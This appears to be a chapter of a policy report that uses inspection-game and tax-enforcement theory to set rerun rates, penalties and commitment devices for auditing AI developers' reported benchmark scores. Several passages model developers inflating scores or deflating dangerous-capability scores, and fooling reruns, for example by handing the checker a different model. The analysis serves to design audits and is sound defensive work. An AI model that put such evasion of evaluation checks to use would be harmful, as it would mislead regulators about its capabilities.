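The IAEA commonly sets its desired detection probability at 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high). The next table gives the exact number of reruns needed to reach each level in a report of 40 results, assuming a rerun always detects a misreported result.

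| False results among 40 | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 36 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The glossary warns that inspectors may not achieve the level they select, because the formula assumes that they recognise every defective item they measure.

To use the formula, an inspector needs a value for *r*. In nuclear safeguards, this comes from physics. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. One example in an IAEA technical manual (1982) is a store of 360 items, each containing 0.375 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty about 22 items to obtain 8 kg, and inspectors need to check 48 for a 95% chance of finding at least one emptied item. In another example, a uranium plant has 12,000 items of 20 kg each,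 and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg, or 75 items. They need to check 470 items, which is 4% of the total, compared with 13% in the plutonium store.

In elections, *r* comes from the margin of victory. Aslam and colleagues assume that a cheat corrupts only as many precincts as needed to change the outcome, and shifts at most 20% of the votes in each to avoid suspicion. A cheat who won by 1% in a county with 400 equal-sized precincts must then have corrupted at least ten. The fewer precincts a cheat corrupts, the more officials must check. Among 500 precincts, they need to check 14 for a 95% chance of catching a cheat who corrupted 100, but 129 if the cheat corrupted ten and 475 if only one. Aslam and colleagues therefore reject rules such as California's, which fixed the audit at 1% of precincts whatever the margin.

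A developer's target can sometimes determine *r* in the same way. Suppose a developer needs to raise its average over 40 tests by half a point to match a rival, and doesn't dare add more than five points to any one score. It must add 20 points in total, so it has to falsify at least four results.

A developer could also add one point to each of 20 results. A sample of four would then include at least one false result about 95% of the time, but even a 2,000-question rerun would detect a one-point lie only 16% of the time. Nuclear inspectors handle this problem by combining quick checks with precise measurements. Quick checks find a "gross defect", where most of the declared material is missing. Precise measurements are needed to find a "partial defect", where some is missing, or a "bias defect", where only a little is. In the uranium example, a state that took no more than a fifth of each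 item would have to tamper with 375 items instead of 75, so the inspectors need only 96 precise measurements alongside their 470 quick checks. Someone checking AI evaluations could likewise re-score the saved outputs behind many results and fully re-run a few.

### How many results a developer would falsify

A developer without a fixed target can choose whatever number of lies pays best. Suppose each false result is worth 50 million dollars if the checker catches nothing. If a rerun exposes even one, the developer loses the gains from all of them and pays a single penalty of 200 million. With detection power again perfect, and *m* standing for the chance that all *r* false results escape, the expected profit in millions is

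*m* × 50*r* − (1 − *m*) × 200.

| False results | 4 reruns | 6 reruns | 8 reruns | 10 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 42 | 16 | −9 | −33 |
| 4 | 58 | 3 | −43 | −80 |
| 8 | 36 | −58 | −118 | −154 |

If the checker re-runs four results, the developer gains most by falsifying either four or five. If the checker re-runs six, the developer gains most by falsifying two. With seven or more reruns, falsifying one result is the best dishonest option, but at eight it gains the developer nothing.

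The developer's best number of lies falls as reruns increase, because each additional lie puts the earlier ones at risk. With four reruns, moving from one lie to two raises the expected gain by 36 million and the expected penalty by 18 million. With ten reruns, the same move raises the expected gain by only 18 million and the expected penalty by 38 million. If the checker reruns enough results, the developer does best to tell one lie or none. A single lie is the hardest to deter because the checker's sample is least likely to include it.

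For other payoffs too, a rerun rate that deters one false result deters any number of them. To deter a single false result, the checker must keep its chance of escape to at most 1/(1 + *G*/*L*), where *G* is the gain from one false result and *L* the penalty. The chance that *r* false results all escape is then at most 1/(1 + *G*/*L*)^*r*. Deterring all *r* only requires that chance to be at most 1/(1 + *rG*/*L*), and this condition is always met because (1 + *G*/*L*)^*r* is never smaller than 1 + *rG*/*L*. In this example, the single-result condition gives a rate of 20%, or eight reruns out of 40.

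Setting the number of re-runs by a detection target can lead to too few or too many for deterrence. A checker that wanted a 50% chance of catching at least one of four false results would re-run seven, which is enough to deter four lies but leaves a single lie with an expected profit of about 6 million. A checker that wanted a 90% chance would re-run 17, more than twice as many as deterrence requires.

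The difference grows with the length of the report. If a tenth of the results are false, the formula gives 18 reruns for a 90% chance of detection in a report of 40 results, and only 23 in a report of 400. But deterring a single lie still requires rerunning 20% of the results, which is 80 reruns in the longer report. To deter it with only ten reruns, the checker would need a penalty of 1.95 billion instead of 200 million.

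The calculation holds only if the developer loses all its gains once the checker exposes one lie. If the checker corrected only the false results in its sample, and the developer kept its gains from the rest, ten reruns would no longer deter lying. Four lies would bring an expected profit of about 10 million, and ten lies about 182 million. After finding one false result, a checker therefore has to re-run the others or withdraw recognition of the whole report. IAEA inspectors can draw up a follow-up sampling plan if they find a defect in their original sample.

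Results are also unlikely to be equally valuable to falsify. Suppose falsifying the headline score is worth 200 million and falsifying each of the other 39 results is worth 50 million. The headline score then needs a re-run probability of 50%, and the others need 20%. If the checker decides separately whether to re-run each result at these rates, it re-runs 8.3 results on average, compared with 20 if it used the 50% rate for all of them. Tax authorities similarly vary their audit rates with declared income.

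Safeguards inspectors check a larger share of the items that hold more material. The 1982 manual's uranium plant has seven groups of items, and inspectors using the formula check about 4% of those that hold 20 kg and 1% of those that hold 5 kg. The manual works through three ways a state could spread a theft of 1,500 kg across the groups. In each case, the state's chance of escaping detection is between 4.3% and 4.9%, just under the 5% that the inspectors had accepted.

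The IAEA manual also solves the problem as a game in which the state chooses which items to falsify to minimise its chance of being caught. The inspectors' best samples for the two largest groups are 479 and 477 items, compared with 470 and 475 from the simple formula. The game includes no gains or penalties, and the state always diverts the full amount. The solution is therefore a good guide to where inspectors should look, but it can't be used to predict whether a state would cheat.

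### Drawing the evaluation tasks at random

Random selection can also influence what a developer trains its model to do. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator that wants models to perform well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator announces how it will draw tasks and score models. After the developer chooses its model, the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

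If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out some important tasks, the developer has no reason to train for them. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list there are circumstances in which the model that is best for the developer is not the best for society.

They then let the evaluator draw a single task at random from its private collection. The developer now trains for all the tasks that it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks they are. It may even prepare for tasks that the evaluator has never heard of, as long as it believes that the evaluator might have them. The resulting loss to society is at most

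4*B* × *TV*,

where *B* is the largest difference in score that any task could show between two models, and *TV* (total variation distance) measures how far the developer's beliefs are from the tasks' real importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. This guarantee is weaker than it looks. The loss can never exceed *B* anyway, so the bound adds nothing unless *TV* is below a quarter.

A score based on one task is very noisy, and drawing more tasks makes it more reliable. But if the evaluator publishes its draws and repeats the exercise, the developer gradually learns which tasks the evaluator tends to use and can specialise in them. In the paper, the evaluator counters this by continually finding and filling gaps in its collection, for example from users' reports of failures. The paper also gives a rough formula for the number of tasks that best balances noise against leaking information to the developer.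 That number is about three when there are 400 possible tasks, the standard deviation between task scores is 0.5, and a tenth of the evaluator's distribution is replaced each round.

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on the scores of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They built a pool of 400 tasks requiring eight skills, but the evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, which covered four skills. A developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible model for society when the evaluator drew tasks at random, but fell well short when it published a list. Over 200 rounds, the loss from leakage kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its collection of tasks, and rose and then fell if it did. The developers were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show how a real company would respond.

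None of this deters misreporting. In the model, the evaluator runs the tests itself, so every score is true, and there is no penalty. A developer that trained narrowly for a published benchmark and reported its score honestly would do badly by Truong and colleagues' standards but pass every rerun.

The two kinds of draw also require different things to be kept secret. The evaluator has to hide its tasks while the developer is training the model. A checker can re-run a public test, and needs to hide only which results it has selected until the developer has submitted the report. If the checker makes a fresh random selection from each report, the developer can't learn anything about the next selection from past ones, although it can learn more if the checker has a fixed budget spread over several years. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can make evaluations harder to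 audit. If the tasks are also kept secret from the checker, it can't re-run them.

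## Penalties and audit rates in models of tax enforcement

The larger the penalty, the fewer reruns a checker needs to deter misreporting. In the earlier worked example, where a developer could gain 50 million dollars from a false result and lose 200 million if caught, the checker had to re-run about 25% of results. With a penalty of 2 billion, it would have to re-run only 3%, and with 20 billion, about 0.3%. Because reruns cost money and threatening a larger penalty costs almost nothing, the cheapest policy seems to be to re-run very few results and set a penalty large enough to ruin any developer who is caught.

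### Rare checks and very large fines

The economist Gary Becker worked out the general version of this argument in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974). He added up three costs to society: the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. He then looked for the probability of conviction and the severity of punishment that minimize the total.

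Raising the probability of conviction takes more police, judges and juries, while raising a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives the money. Suppose offenders care only about the expected punishment, which is the probability of conviction times the punishment. If the state halves the probability and doubles the fine, the number of offences stays the same and the state saves money. It can repeat this until the probability is close to zero.

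In Becker's formula, a convicted offender keeps the proceeds and then receives the punishment, so the punishment corresponds to *G* + *L* in the deterrence condition. Halving the rerun rate in the example requires doubling *G* + *L* from 250 million to 500 million, which means raising the penalty from 200 million to 450 million.

The argument is even stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin worries them more than frequent small fines with the same average. It fails if they enjoy risk, as Becker thought many criminals did. He based this on early American data on seven felonies, which suggested that the probability of conviction usually affected crime more than the length of the sentence. The cheapest policy for such offenders includes a real chance of getting caught.

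### Objections to very large penalties

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if the developer in the example had only 100 million to lose, the checker would have to re-run 42% of its results, however large a fine the law allowed. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection*, study a government that buys from a supplier whose costs it can't see. If the government could punish without limit, an arbitrarily small chance of inspection would be enough to keep the supplier honest. They assume instead that the supplier can always leave the deal without a loss, which makes inspections a substantial expense.

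This objection is weaker against a very large developer, though such a company may also have more to gain. But a penalty that ruined the company would hurt other people too. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, a survey of tax evasion theory, recalls Adam Smith's complaint that penalties often ruined tax evaders and so deprived the community of any benefit it might have had from their capital.

Large penalties also fall on honest developers if the checker makes mistakes. If no investigation follows a flag, an honest developer that fails a rerun pays the full penalty. With a penalty of 200 million, the checker must re-run 26% of results, and an honest developer has a 1.3% chance of losing 200 million on each result. With a penalty of 20 billion, the checker must re-run only 0.33%, and the honest developer has about one chance in 6,000 of losing 20 billion. The average loss per result is about 3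 million in both cases, but few companies would consider the two risks equal. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, adds that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because honesty no longer protects them. The private repeat test described earlier would prevent most of this harm.

Becker himself noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very severe. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, the law prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom imposed it. A regulator that could only fine a developer 2 billion or let it go might also seldom impose the fine. If it did so in one proven case out of ten and let the developer keep its gain in the others, the required rerun rate would rise from 3% to about 31%, which is higher than the rate required under the original penalty.

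Stigler's main objection is that a maximum penalty for small offences leaves offenders no reason to avoid bigger ones. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Likewise, a developer that would go bankrupt for overstating a score by two points loses nothing more by adding another ten. Even if the penalty is high enough to deter every developer that judges the odds correctly, it should still grow with the size of the lie, because some developers will misjudge them.

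Finally, a developer can spend money to avoid getting caught. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, give the example of Volkswagen, which found that a new engine would break American emissions rules and wrote software to fool the tests. They credit Malik (1990) with showing that a higher penalty can make such concealment worthwhile.

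Suppose a developer could spend 10 million on a trick, such as giving the checker a different model, that cuts a rerun's chance of catching a false report from 80% to 10%. At the original penalty of 200 million, no rerun rate would deter the developer from lying. At 2 billion, the checker would have to re-run about 20% of results, compared with 3% if the trick were impossible. The larger penalty still helps, but much less than Becker's argument suggests. If the trick always worked, the developer would gain 40 million from lying however large the penalty was.

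A higher penalty also makes such tricks more valuable to a developer that already has something to hide. With a rerun rate of 25%, the trick saves the developer an expected 44 million when the penalty is 200 million, and 359 million when it is 2 billion. Distefano and Reito (2025), in *Catch Laffer If You Can*, find a similar limit in a model where a taxpayer tries to conceal income and the tax agency tries to detect it. Once both are doing so, a larger fine doesn't change the government's expected revenue.

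One answer is to treat companies more leniently if they report a problem than if they hide it. In Wang and colleagues' model, the inspecting party pays part of the cost of fixing a reported problem, and reporting never costs the company more than hiding the problem would have. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. A checker could also be more lenient with developers that correct a report before they learn which results the checker will re-run.

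### Tax evasion as a gamble

In Becker's model, an offender either commits a crime or doesn't. A taxpayer also decides how much income to hide, much as a developer decides how many points to add to a reported score. Allingham and Sandmo (1972) model this as an investment decision in which declared income is the safe asset, since the taxpayer knows the tax on it, and hidden income is the risky asset.

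Let *t* be the tax rate, *θ* the higher rate that a taxpayer pays on hidden income if the agency finds it, and *q* the chance that it does. Hiding a dollar saves *t* if the agency misses it and costs an extra *θ* − *t* if the agency finds it. The taxpayer hides some income whenever

*t* > *qθ*.

With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, evasion pays unless the chance of detection is at least one half. This threshold doesn't depend on how much the taxpayer dislikes risk. Below it, even a cautious person gains by hiding a very small amount, and caution only affects how much more they hide.

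Sandmo notes that realistic audit rates are well below 10%, so we would expect almost everyone to evade tax. He offers several reasons why they may not. People may overestimate the risk of being caught, and those whose employers report their wages would almost certainly be caught if they evaded. Fear of disgrace or a bad conscience may also deter people.

In the original model, the fine is a percentage of the hidden income. If the tax rate rises from 30% to 45% and the penalty rate stays at 60%, the detection chance needed to deter evasion rises from 50% to 75%. In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out that many tax laws instead set the fine as a multiple of the tax evaded, so the fine rises with the gain from evasion. If a caught evader pays the tax plus a fine of the same size, the required detection chance is 50% at any tax rate. A higher tax still makes the taxpayer poorer, and poorer people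 are usually assumed to take fewer risks. The model therefore predicts less evasion when taxes rise, which most evidence from real taxpayers contradicts.

Yitzhaki's correction is useful for setting penalties on developers. With a fixed penalty, a rerun rate of 25% deterred a developer that stood to gain 50 million from misreporting, but not one that stood to gain 100 million. If the penalty is always four times the gain, the same rerun rate deters both developers.

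A penalty proportional to the number of false points works less well. The next table shows the rerun rate needed to deter lies of different sizes under three penalties. As before, each point is worth 10 million, and the developer and checker each use 2,000 questions.

| Size of lie | Fixed penalty of 200 million | 40 million per point | Whichever is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 31% | impossible | 31% |
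| 2 points | 26% | 58% | 26% |
| 3 points | 22% | 34% | 22% |
| 5 points | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 10 points | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 points | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The fixed penalty is too small to deter large lies. The proportional penalty doesn't deter small lies, because reruns rarely detect them and the developer loses little when they do. If the penalty were a flat 200 million or 40 million per point, whichever is larger, re-running 32% of results would deter a lie of any size.

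If a small lie moves a score across a capability threshold, the penalty should depend on the developer's gain, not on the number of points misreported. In the earlier example, a developer gained 150 million by hiding slightly more than two points, and with 2,000 questions even re-running every result wouldn't deter it. If the penalty were four times the gain, or 600 million, re-running about 57% of results would deter it. But someone must then work out what the developer gained by avoiding safeguards, which is much harder than calculating unpaid tax.

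### Audit rates that depend on the report

Tax agencies can read a return before deciding whether to audit it. They have little reason to suspect someone who declares a very high income, because taxpayers who lie usually understate their income.

This work starts from Robert Townsend's 1979 model, which *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) summarises. An entrepreneur knows how much a project has earned, and the investor can find out only by paying for a check. The best contract resembles a loan. The entrepreneur makes a fixed repayment, and the investor checks only when the entrepreneur reports too little income to repay. An entrepreneur who reports enough income to repay gains nothing by misstating the amount, because the repayment doesn't depend on it.

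Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, apply a similar idea to tax. In their model, the tax agency audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody who reports more. They prove that this cutoff rule never does worse than auditing all taxpayers at the same random rate. It is also the cheapest way to get truthful reports if taxes and fines are lump sums that don't vary with income.

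That condition matters for AI evaluations. If a checker re-ran every programming score above 80% and none below, a developer with a true score of 74% could claim 79.9% without risking a re-run. A cutoff works better for a capability threshold, provided all scores on the safe side bring the same benefit. The checker then re-runs only scores on that side, because a developer gains nothing by falsely reporting a score on the other side.

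Even there, the checker usually doesn't need to re-run every such score. If a caught liar loses more than an undetected one gains, checking every score deters lying more strongly than necessary. The checker can lower the rate until lying is barely unprofitable and save the cost of the other reruns. Similarly, in Ahmadzadeh's main model, an inspector who can commit to a policy never does best by checking every report in a range.

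Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) models a tax collector who doesn't know how wealthy each person is and audits at random, at rates that depend on the report. In the most efficient schemes, people who report more wealth pay more and are less likely to be audited, and the collector gives rebates after audits. Border and Sobel assume that neither side minds risk. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits can also be best when the person reporting dislikes risk.

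Rebates reward honest people when a liar would probably be caught. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann find that the government in their model should pay its supplier only the reported cost if it doesn't inspect, and a bonus if it inspects and finds the report true. Paying the bonus without an inspection would reward liars too.

For a developer, let *B* be the value of passing a rerun. Honest developers pass with probability 1 − *α* and liars with probability 1 − *w*, so the deterrence condition becomes

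*p* ≥ *G* / [*w*(*G* + *L*) − *αF* + (*w* − *α*)*B*].

In the worked example, a bonus of 50 million lowers the required rate only from 25% to 21%. It helps more when the developer can't pay a large penalty. If *L* is 50 million instead of 200 million, the same bonus lowers the rate from 63% to 43%. But a cash bonus would cost about 20 million for each honest result. A public mark of verification that customers valued would be far cheaper.

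All these results assume that the agency can announce its audit rates and keep to them. Reinganum and Wilde dropped that assumption in a 1986 paper. In their model, the agency sees each return and then audits it only if it finds the audit worthwhile. It still audits low reports more often than high ones, but taxpayers now under-report their income.

### Making every lie equally unprofitable

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a simple rule for setting a different audit rate for each possible report. In their model, many people apply for benefits, loans or tax relief. Each person has a true type, such as a level of savings, and receives a payoff that depends on the type they report. An audit always exposes a lie. The audit rate for report *k* is

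*p*ₖ = (payoffₖ − *u*) / penaltyₖ,

where *u* is the expected value of a lie. Someone who falsely reports *k* receives the payoff and risks the penalty, so on average they get payoffₖ − *p*ₖ × penaltyₖ, which the rule makes equal to *u* for every *k*. People whose honest payoff is above *u* tell the truth, and people whose honest payoff is below it lie. To make everyone honest, the auditor sets *u* just below the lowest honest payoff.

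For example, suppose that a programming score can be low, medium or high, and that these scores are worth 20, 50 and 100 million to a developer. A developer caught lying must give up its payoff and pay another 200 million. Setting *u* at 20 million gives these rates:

| Reported score | Payoff (millions) | Penalty if false (millions) | Rerun rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 220 | 0% |
| Medium | 50 | 250 | 12% |
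| High | 100 | 300 | 26.7% |

A developer with a low true score expects 20 million from reporting it honestly, 50 − 0.12 × 250 = 20 million from claiming a medium score, and 100 − 0.267 × 300 = 20 million from claiming a high one. If the checker instead re-ran 20% of both medium and high scores, a false medium score would bring nothing and a false high score would bring 40 million. Developers would then lie about high scores, while some of the reruns of medium scores would be wasted.

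Suppose 100 developers report honestly, with 50 low scores, 30 medium and 20 high. The checker then re-runs about nine results on average. A single rate for everyone would have to be 26.7%, which would mean about 27 reruns.

At exactly these rates, developers with low scores are indifferent between honesty and lying. Das and colleagues assume that anyone who is indifferent does whatever is worst for the auditor. One of their examples has two possible reports and a critical audit rate of 25%. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is almost 1.875. At exactly 25%, everyone may lie, which would give the auditor only 0.25. No rate is optimal in this example, because the auditor can always improve on a rate above 25% by moving slightly closer to 25%. They therefore give an algorithm that gets as close as the auditor likes to the best payoff the auditor can guarantee.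 In the table above, rates of 12.4% and 27% would make every lie worth 19 million, and honesty would be strictly better.

The algorithm maximises the auditor's payoff, which doesn't always make everyone honest. When most people are of the highest type, the auditor may do better by letting everyone claim to be of that type. A checker that wants honest reports from everyone has to choose *u* with that aim.

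A fixed budget can also fail if many developers misreport at once. Nine reruns are enough when the 100 developers are honest. But if they all claimed high scores, each would have only a 9% chance of a rerun, and a false high score would bring 73 million, so none would want to be the only honest one. Das and colleagues prove that below a certain budget, everyone claiming the highest type is an equilibrium under any audit policy. Here that budget is one-sixth of the number of developers, so the checker needs the capacity for at least 17 reruns even if it normally uses nine. With a larger budget, it can rule out this outcome by changing its rerun rates when the pattern of reports looks wrong. This requires knowing how true scores are distributed, which would be hard for new AI models. The proof also assumes so many people that no single report affects the pattern, whereas there are only a few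 leading AI developers.

The paper leaves imperfect audits for future work, but they can change which lie is hardest to deter. Suppose that a rerun detects a lie of one level half the time and a lie of two levels 95% of the time. The checker must then re-run 24% of medium scores. Re-running 28% of high scores would stop developers with low scores from claiming them, but the checker must re-run about a third to stop developers with medium scores as well. The hardest developers to deter are now those whose true scores are close to the one they want to claim, whereas with perfect audits they were those with the lowest scores.

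### Which scores to re-run most often

The same rule applies when developers deflate results, but the lowest scores then need the most reruns, rather than the highest. Suppose a low score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge saves the developer 150 million in safeguards and delays, a medium score saves 60 million and a high score saves nothing. A developer caught lying again loses the saving and another 200 million. If a rerun detects 80% of lies, the checker needs to re-run 54% of low scores, as before, but only 29% of medium scores and no high ones.

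A high score on the same test can also benefit the developer. If it attracted drug companies and brought in 40 million, a developer that hid the capability would lose that income, so the required rates would fall to 39% for low scores and 10% for medium ones. The checker should therefore consider everything a score brings the developer, not only the safeguards it avoids.

These rates put most of the burden on developers whose models are harmless. At a rerun rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the checker would wrongly flag 2.7% of honest low scores. One way to offset this burden, based on Border and Sobel's rebates, is to pay honest developers for the staff time and delay that each rerun causes.

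## What happens when the checker cannot commit to a rerun rate

Suppose a checker announces that it will re-run 25% of results, and every developer believes it and reports honestly. Once the reports are in, the checker can save money by skipping the reruns without tempting anyone to lie. Developers can foresee this, so they won't believe the announcement, and they again have a reason to lie.

### The equilibrium without commitment

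The small game at the start of the report had the same problem, and its only equilibrium was mixed. The same method works when reruns miss some false results. Leaving out false alarms is simplest, and they barely affect the rerun rate.

The developer is indifferent between honesty and lying when

*p* = *G* / [*w*(*G* + *L*)],

which is the lowest rate that satisfies the deterrence condition. For the checker, let *c* be the cost of a rerun and *B* the benefit of catching a false result instead of missing it. If a share *x* of results is false, a rerun catches a false one with probability *xw*, so it brings the checker *xwB* on average. If this is more than *c*, the checker should re-run everything, and if it is less, nothing. The checker is willing to re-run only some results when the two are equal, which gives

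*x* = *c* / (*wB*).

This example uses the usual gain of 50 million dollars, penalty of 200 million and detection power of 0.8. If a rerun costs the checker 1 million and a catch is worth 20 million to it, the checker re-runs 25% of results, the same rate as with commitment, but 6.25% of results are now false. Developers can't all be honest in this equilibrium, because the checker would have no reason to pay for reruns if every result were true.

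This can happen without any developer choosing at random whether to lie. If some developers gain more from lying than others, those with the most to gain lie and the rest are honest. The rerun rate settles where 6.25% of results are false, and *G* is the gain of a developer for whom lying and honesty are equally worthwhile.

The misreporting rate depends only on quantities that concern the checker, such as the cost of a rerun and the value of a catch. Halving the cost of a rerun would halve misreporting, to about 3%. If a catch were worth less than 1.25 million, the checker would never re-run anything, even if every result were false. A longer test can also reduce misreporting. When a score was overstated by five points, moving from 500 questions to 2,000 raised detection power from 0.48 to 0.94. At the same cost per rerun, this would cut misreporting from 10.4% to 5.3%, but if the longer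 test cost more than about twice as much per rerun, misreporting would rise.

### The paradox of penalties

If the penalty doubles to 400 million, the rerun rate falls to 50/(0.8 × 450), or about 14%, but misreporting stays at 6.25%, because *L* doesn't appear in *c*/(*wB*). If the checker kept re-running 25% of results, the larger penalty would make every developer honest. But the checker would find too few false results to justify its costs, so it would cut back until lying was as attractive as before.

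The larger penalty even leaves slightly more false results undetected, 5.6% of all results compared with 5%, because developers lie just as often and the checker reruns fewer results. The checker is no better off, since for every 100 results it saves about 11 million on reruns but loses about 11 million by catching fewer false results.

Tsebelis (1989) made this argument about crime in general in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of a police patrol as fixed, as they could the chance of rain, because the police respond to drivers. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating it as fixed the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. When a game has only a mixed equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's behaviour, so heavier penalties for speeding lead to fewer patrols and the same amount of speeding.

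This result contradicts Becker, who expected a higher penalty to reduce crime if the probability of conviction stayed the same. Both conclusions hold in their own models, because Becker's state sets that probability as policy, while the police in Tsebelis's game decide whether to patrol based on their own payoffs.

### Where the paradox fails

The paradox holds only if the checker can always re-run more results. Suppose it can re-run at most 20%. With a penalty of 200 million, it would have to re-run 25% to deter misreporting, so every developer misreports. With a penalty of 400 million, it has to re-run only 14%, which is within its capacity, and misreporting drops from 100% to 6.25%. A higher penalty can therefore greatly reduce misreporting when the checker is short of money or staff, but once the checker can re-run as many results as it needs to, raising the penalty further doesn't reduce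 misreporting any more.

The paradox also assumes that the penalty doesn't affect what the checker gains from a catch. In Avenhaus's model of Munich's ticket inspectors, the transport association keeps the fines. If a check costs *e* and the fine is *b*, the share of passengers who dodge the fare is *e*/*b*, so doubling the fine halves the dodging. With an invented fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1 per check, the association checks 5% of passengers and 1.7% dodge. With a fine of €120, it checks 2.5% and 0.8% dodge. The higher fine still leads to fewer checks, but each catch brings in more money, so fewer dodgers are enough to cover the cost of checking.

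The same would happen with AI evaluations if the checker kept the fines. Suppose half of the developer's penalty is a fine paid to the checker and half is lost business and trust. With a penalty of 200 million, catching a misreport is worth 120 million to the checker instead of 20 million, and misreporting falls from 6.25% to 1%. With a penalty of 400 million, it falls to about 0.6%.

Other political scientists soon challenged Tsebelis. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*, Bianco argues that the model should repeat the game. A checker that expects to deal with the same developers next year may re-run results this year to show that it will do what it says. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) models one inspector who plans ahead and a population of would-be criminals who don't, and finds that the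 inspector does as well as one who can commit to an inspection rate.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment: Further Reflections*, conclude that whether the paradox holds in a game depends on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. A shared rerun budget might link developers in this way, since each rerun of one company's results leaves less money for checking the others. Economists have also tested the paradox in laboratory experiments.

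I think the main policy lesson of the paradox is that it matters who chooses the rerun rate. If a legislature doubles the penalty for misreporting but lets the checker decide how much to re-run, the only effect may be that the checker re-runs less.

### What an inspector gains by committing

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 how much the outcome changes when the inspector can commit to an inspection rate. Von Stengel, who extends the result to repeated violations, describes an inspector who decides whether to inspect with a "roulette wheel" whose odds the inspectee can verify. The inspector inspects at the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium, but the inspectee now obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. As in Avenhaus's treaty model, an indifferent inspectee still complies. Only the inspector can announce its strategy first, since an inspectee can hardly announce that it plans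 to break the rules.

The next table applies this to the example, assuming that an undetected false result does 20 million of harm, that the checker counts this harm as its own loss, and that catching a false result undoes all the harm.

| Can the checker commit? | Penalty (millions) | Rerun rate | False results | Checker's loss per 100 results (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 200 | 25% | 6.25% | 125 |
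| No | 400 | 14% | 6.25% | 125 |
| Yes | 200 | 25% | 0% | 25 |
| Yes | 400 | 14% | 0% | 14 |

At the original penalty, commitment cuts the checker's loss by four-fifths without any extra reruns. The developer loses nothing from commitment, since its expected payoff is zero in every row. With commitment, a larger penalty also lets the checker re-run less without anyone starting to lie, as Becker expected.

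The checker has to commit to the length of the test and the permitted gap as well as the rerun rate. Otherwise, it could promise to re-run 25% of results and then save money by using only 100 questions each time. Its power to detect a five-point lie would then be about 0.18, and the lie would bring an expected profit of about 39 million. The inspector in Avenhaus and Okada's model also announces its test in advance, and they report that various international safeguards systems follow this "inspector-leadership principle".

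### Making the announcement credible

Developers can see which results the checker re-ran, but not the probability it used. A checker that applies a 25% rate to each of 40 results will re-run six or fewer about one time in ten, so a checker that secretly used a lower rate could blame chance for the small number of re-runs.

A public lottery would commit the checker to a rerun rate. After developers file their reports, someone would draw lots in front of witnesses to choose which results to re-run, using odds or a number of reruns fixed in advance. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public randomisation device. The checker would also have to publish the outcome of every rerun, because the lottery shows only which results the checker was supposed to re-run.

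A law could instead require the checker to re-run a minimum share of results. The checker would no longer set the rate, but someone would still have to choose the right minimum and raise it if the gain from lying grew. The checker would also be tempted to meet the quota with the cheapest reruns that qualified.

Another option is to give the checker a budget that it can spend only on reruns, so that skipping one saves it nothing. This makes *c* effectively zero in the formula for misreporting. The share of false results is then also effectively zero, provided that the budget covers the rerun rate needed for deterrence. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (Yim, 2009) studies this use of a budget. As in the model of Das and colleagues, the budget may have to cover more reruns than the checker normally needs, in case many developers start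 lying at once.

Quotas and budgets move the commitment problem from the checker to whoever controls them. If reruns find no misreporting for several years, a finance ministry may see them as an obvious place to save money, even though the reruns may be the reason there was none to find. A budget fixed for several years would be more credible than one the ministry reviews every year.

### Paying the checker for catches

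A government could motivate the checker to re-run results instead of forcing it to. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) quotes a 1974 paper in which Becker and Stigler compare punishing enforcers for weak enforcement with rewarding them for success, and favor rewards.

In the mixed equilibrium, a reward for each catch raises *B* and so reduces misreporting, but never to zero, because a checker paid only for catches would have no reason to rerun results if every developer were honest. A large enough reward can even make the checker prefer dishonest developers. If the checker that keeps a fine of 100 million announced a rerun rate just below 25%, every developer would lie, and the checker would make nearly 4 million per result after subtracting the harm from undetected lies. If it announced a rate just above 25%, every developer would be honest and it would lose 0.25 million per result.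 Given the power to commit, this checker would therefore choose the lower rate. Maschler's result doesn't apply to it, since von Stengel's proof requires that the inspector prefer compliance at the announced rate. Sending the fines to the treasury would remove the checker's incentive to encourage lying.

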